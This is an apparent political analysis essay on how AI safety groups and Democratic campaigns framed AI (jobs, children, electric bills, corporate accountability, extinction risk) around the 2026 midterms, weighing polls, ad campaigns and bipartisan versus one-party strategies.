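Some progressives would be unlikely to partner with AI safety groups whatever the bill said. Jackson describes a camp that considers AI inherently extractive and thinks it can only do harm. Safety groups want models tested before release to make AI safer, but this camp doesn't want AI at all.

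### From extinction to jobs, children and corporate power

Democrats had settled on an economic message about AI before most of them said anything about catastrophic risk. In September 2025, that message was about workers and inequality, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). Safety groups seeking Democratic allies had to fit in with that message or compete with it.

Bores told Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that he would be the biggest obstacle to the industry's "unbridled control over the American worker, over our kids, over the environment," though his best-known law addressed none of those issues. Weigel thought attacking the industry "worked every Democratic muscle." Protecting children from chatbots reminded Democrats of fighting tobacco companies in the 1990s, and accusing Republicans of giving Big Tech whatever it wanted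 was familiar populism.

Message tests had also found that extinction warnings did not keep people engaged, while nearer harms raised their concern. But extinction was not an unpopular message by 2026. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* describes a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by the polling firm Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, an advocacy group with the same director as Guardrails Alliance. Between 60 and 65 percent in each state agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival. About three-quarters supported guaranteed jobs for people laid off because of AI.

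The jobs message leads by 10 to 15 points, but one question is about what might eventually happen and the other is about a benefit that the government would pay for. Neither question shows what would change someone's vote.

The same poll tested a message about money. About 85 percent of respondents were concerned about AI companies and executives spending to influence the midterms, compared with roughly 72 percent concerned about money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from AI super PACs. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Action, predicted that such help could be "a huge liability in November." But most of the industry network's candidates won. People tend to tell pollsters that something bad would put them off a candidate, and many voters never learn who paid for an ad.

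Campaign ads may be better evidence than polls. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which paid ads used a message about holding technology companies accountable, and cites estimates of about $60 million in combined spending. By its count, Democrats and their allies ran two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The most common theme tied technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. A Nebraska ad, for instance, attacked Senator Pete Ricketts for supporting tax giveaways to Meta. Some ads warned about the dangers of AI, while others promised to protect children or linked AI to denials of health coverage.

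The Tech Oversight Project argues that more than 130 campaigns would not have reached the same conclusion by accident, because campaigns test a message carefully before spending heavily on it. That is partly right, but campaigns hire the same pollsters and copy each other's ads, so these weren't 136 independent tests. The campaigns were also looking for whatever hurt Republicans most, and a message can do that without building support for frontier safety rules.

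### Tomorrow Together's tests

Tomorrow Together, a Democratic campaign group rather than a safety group, has made the largest announced effort to learn how Democrats should talk about AI. Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy started it in September 2026. Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026) reported that the group was spending $4 million against four vulnerable House Republicans, betting that voters were angrier about AI than either party realized. Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, described what appears to be the same campaign as a test of the power of AI anxiety in four swing districts.

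The four races were a poor test of the ads, because many vulnerable Republicans lost in that wave year without facing any AI ads. To measure the ads' effect, the group would have had to withhold them from some similar districts, or from randomly chosen voters within each district, and compare the results.

Polling before and after the ads would have helped only a little, because opinion was shifting independently of the ads that autumn and other campaigns were advertising in the same places.

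On November 13, as Democrats met in Denver to celebrate the midterms, the group announced a study of how to talk to voters about AI, with $1.1 million in initial funding. It had spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation, according to Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*. Maddie Kriger, its chief program officer, said that worse AI incidents were possible in the next year and that the group wanted to be ready "to help people and take action."

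Preparing for incidents is sensible. After Jacob Coxon resigned, politicians had about a day to decide what they thought, and a group with tested language and a finished bill could have given them something more specific to endorse than guardrails in general. But if the research measures only which words win votes, it may lead to a response to the next incident that does nothing to prevent another.

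### One party or both

Public First and Americans for Responsible Innovation chose to work with both parties. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads Americans for Responsible Innovation and co-founded Public First with a Republican. Public First presents itself as a cross-party effort for transparency and risk oversight, according to Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* (2026).

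The main reason to work with Republicans is that Democrats will still need Republican votes in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act has Republican sponsors because Lori Trahan wrote it with a Republican.

The approach could also help in Republican states. At a panel that Keith covered, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, spoke about his bill to make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems, which are the central parts of SB 53. Fiefia withdrew the bill earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back in the coming session. Making the case for it would have been harder if Utah Republicans saw frontier safety as a Democratic cause.

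Because Public First worked with both parties, it could not easily attack Trump for siding with the industry, promise unions a veto over automation, or campaign against billionaires in general. It also spent money on Republicans, most of whom lost, and some progressives think the network is too close to Anthropic.

Groups that work only with Democrats can use the contrast with Trump, who opposes strict rules that most voters in both parties want. Flaherty told Riccardi that AI had been "a jump ball" at the start of the campaign and that Democrats now had the lead. A September YouGov poll of nearly 1,500 people gives this claim some support. Likely voters in that poll trusted Democrats more than Republicans on AI, according to Mills and Curi, but the Democrats' lead was only two points in the AP-NORC poll taken a few days later.

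Tomorrow Together's critics could point to David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, who told the same Denver conference that AI is the rare issue on which voters in both parties embrace regulation. Democrats gain votes from an issue by making Republicans look wrong about it, but getting a bill past a filibuster takes agreement between the parties. If Democrats spend two years telling voters that safety rules are a Democratic idea, some Republicans may turn against the rules. The parties have a good deal of agreement to lose, since between 54 and 60 percent of Republicans in the three-state poll thought AI could threaten humanity's survival.

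The better defense of working with one party is that Republican politicians may be harder to win over than Republican voters. Trump can punish a senator who crosses him, and Carson can't prevent that. A large Democratic win on AI might frighten Republicans into cooperating. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has already distanced himself from Trump on AI, but he began before the midterms, so his shift isn't evidence that losing elections changes Republicans' minds.

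AI safety groups also needed Democrats who were willing to speak out. *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that party strategists had advised candidates not to antagonize pro-AI groups, which had more than $300 million. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collaborative said a candidate who might face $20 million in hostile ads would often find it "easier to say nothing." He expected members to fear voters more than the industry after the election, a change that groups such as Guardrails Alliance had been spending money to bring about.

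### Whether leading with jobs or data centers is honest

A safety group that wants to slow the training of dangerous models could find a town angry about its electric bills and pay for the campaign against a data center there without ever mentioning models. The residents might be happy with the result. But the group would have used their worry for a purpose it didn't disclose, and if they found out, they would have a reason to distrust the next safety group that offered help. Such a discovery would be damaging because harms groups already suspected in 2023 that extinction warnings served someone else's interests.

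A group can choose what to emphasize without being dishonest. One test is whether it would support a measure that did nothing about catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation passes this test with the workers' letter, because protecting workers from layoffs and surveillance does not make a model less able to help someone build a weapon.

Even an honest message can lead to the wrong law, because legislators usually write the bills they promised in their campaign ads. The table shows the kind of law each message tends to produce.

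| Message | Law it points toward | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electric bills | Data centers pay for their own power | Almost none |
| Jobs | Limits on automated firing, or a tax to pay for new jobs | Almost none |
| Children | Lawsuits and safeguards for chatbots | Small, unless liability covers every kind of harm |
| Corporate accountability | Audits, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Large, if auditors must look at severe risks |
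| Extinction | Tests before release, power to pause, or a ban | Direct |

Corporate accountability looks like the best compromise message. A member of Congress who promised to hold Big Tech accountable can vote for an annual audit without having to explain a change of subject, and an audit does hold companies accountable. Promising lower electric bills gives a member no particular reason to vote for one. Newsom now uses the accountability message. Walters quotes him as saying, when he presented his November report, that Trump was "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse," a complaint about companies regulating themselves that doesn't depend on how likely extinction is.

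People who want safety groups to lead with catastrophic risk have good evidence from September. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (The Big Picture, 2026) lists Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona among the leaders who responded to Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A year earlier, Kelly's main AI proposal had been a trust fund for apprenticeships. Senator Chris Murphy wrote of companies in a "blind race to build a death machine first," the kind of language that no ad about electric bills had drawn from senators.

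After the midterms, former governor Jerry Brown told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the most consequential danger was that terrorists or other bad actors would use AI "to engineer a pathogen that kills millions," Walters reports. Brown isn't running for office, so his remark is better evidence of what a prominent Democrat may think than of what a candidate can safely say.

The answers to Coxon were mostly statements, however, and few campaigns can count on events like the break-ins that preceded his warning. Including a date also weakens the warning as a message. If nothing terrible happens by 2030, people who supported rules because of that prediction may conclude that the rules were unnecessary, even if the rules prevented a disaster.

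I think safety groups would do better to state both concerns and ask for separate laws on each. Trahan comes close to this in her December essay. She lists catastrophic risk first among the issues Congress should address, then says that voters "expect us to do more than merely prevent an AI-induced disaster." They also want to know who is responsible when an AI agent hurts someone and whether their jobs will exist in five years. Because she states both concerns, people who support her over liability or jobs could not later complain that she hid her concern about catastrophic risk.

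However, this approach creates more opponents. Greg Casar has been promoting a ban on superintelligence together with an AI tax to pay for a jobs program, according to Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push*. He also wants limits on AI surveillance, and hopes to work on them with conservatives who distrust the government. A Republican might support those limits but oppose the tax, and would then vote against a bill that combined them, so Casar also has a practical reason to keep the proposals separate.

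### Groups competing for the party's 2028 position

Trahan's essay appeared in a Transformer series on the next presidential election. Another article in the series, about the fight to shape Democrats' AI policy, describes "a wave of campaigns and movements," and its web address includes the names Tomorrow Together, Who Decides and CSAIP. It is unclear what CSAIP stands for, who runs or funds CSAIP and Who Decides, and whether either is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk. CSAIP is separate from the similarly named CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models.

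Tomorrow Together's likely direction is easier to judge. In The New Republic's *The Three Senate Banking Democrats Who Might Roast Jensen Huang Today*, Flaherty said that corruption, "big-tech excesses," the human effects of AI and competition with China would be at the center of the presidential race. He was discussing a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and chip sales to China, which gave him a reason to stress corruption and China that week. He did not mention loss of control over AI. If his group's research confirms his list, it may give Democratic candidates very good advice on how to talk about AI companies without addressing when the government should stop a model.

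Other groups want to move the party in different directions. The American Innovation Policy Forum, which Obama and Biden alumni started, is turning listening sessions into recommendations, and Ron Conway's Project Blueprint is trying to reconcile the party with the AI industry. The Tech Oversight Project wants Democrats to reject "Silicon Valley fundraisers, and light-touch approaches," and warns that Democrats would hurt themselves in 2028 by breaking their campaign promises. It would presumably see Conway's project as the return to business as usual that it fears.

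These groups will also have to deal with Schumer again. Senate Democrats reelected him as their leader on December 1 over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, and Schumer hasn't said whether he wants one, according to Lau and colleagues. Safety groups may find state capitals more receptive. Democrats flipped six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. Groups that want another audit law like Illinois's can start there in January without needing support from Schumer, four Republican senators or Trump.
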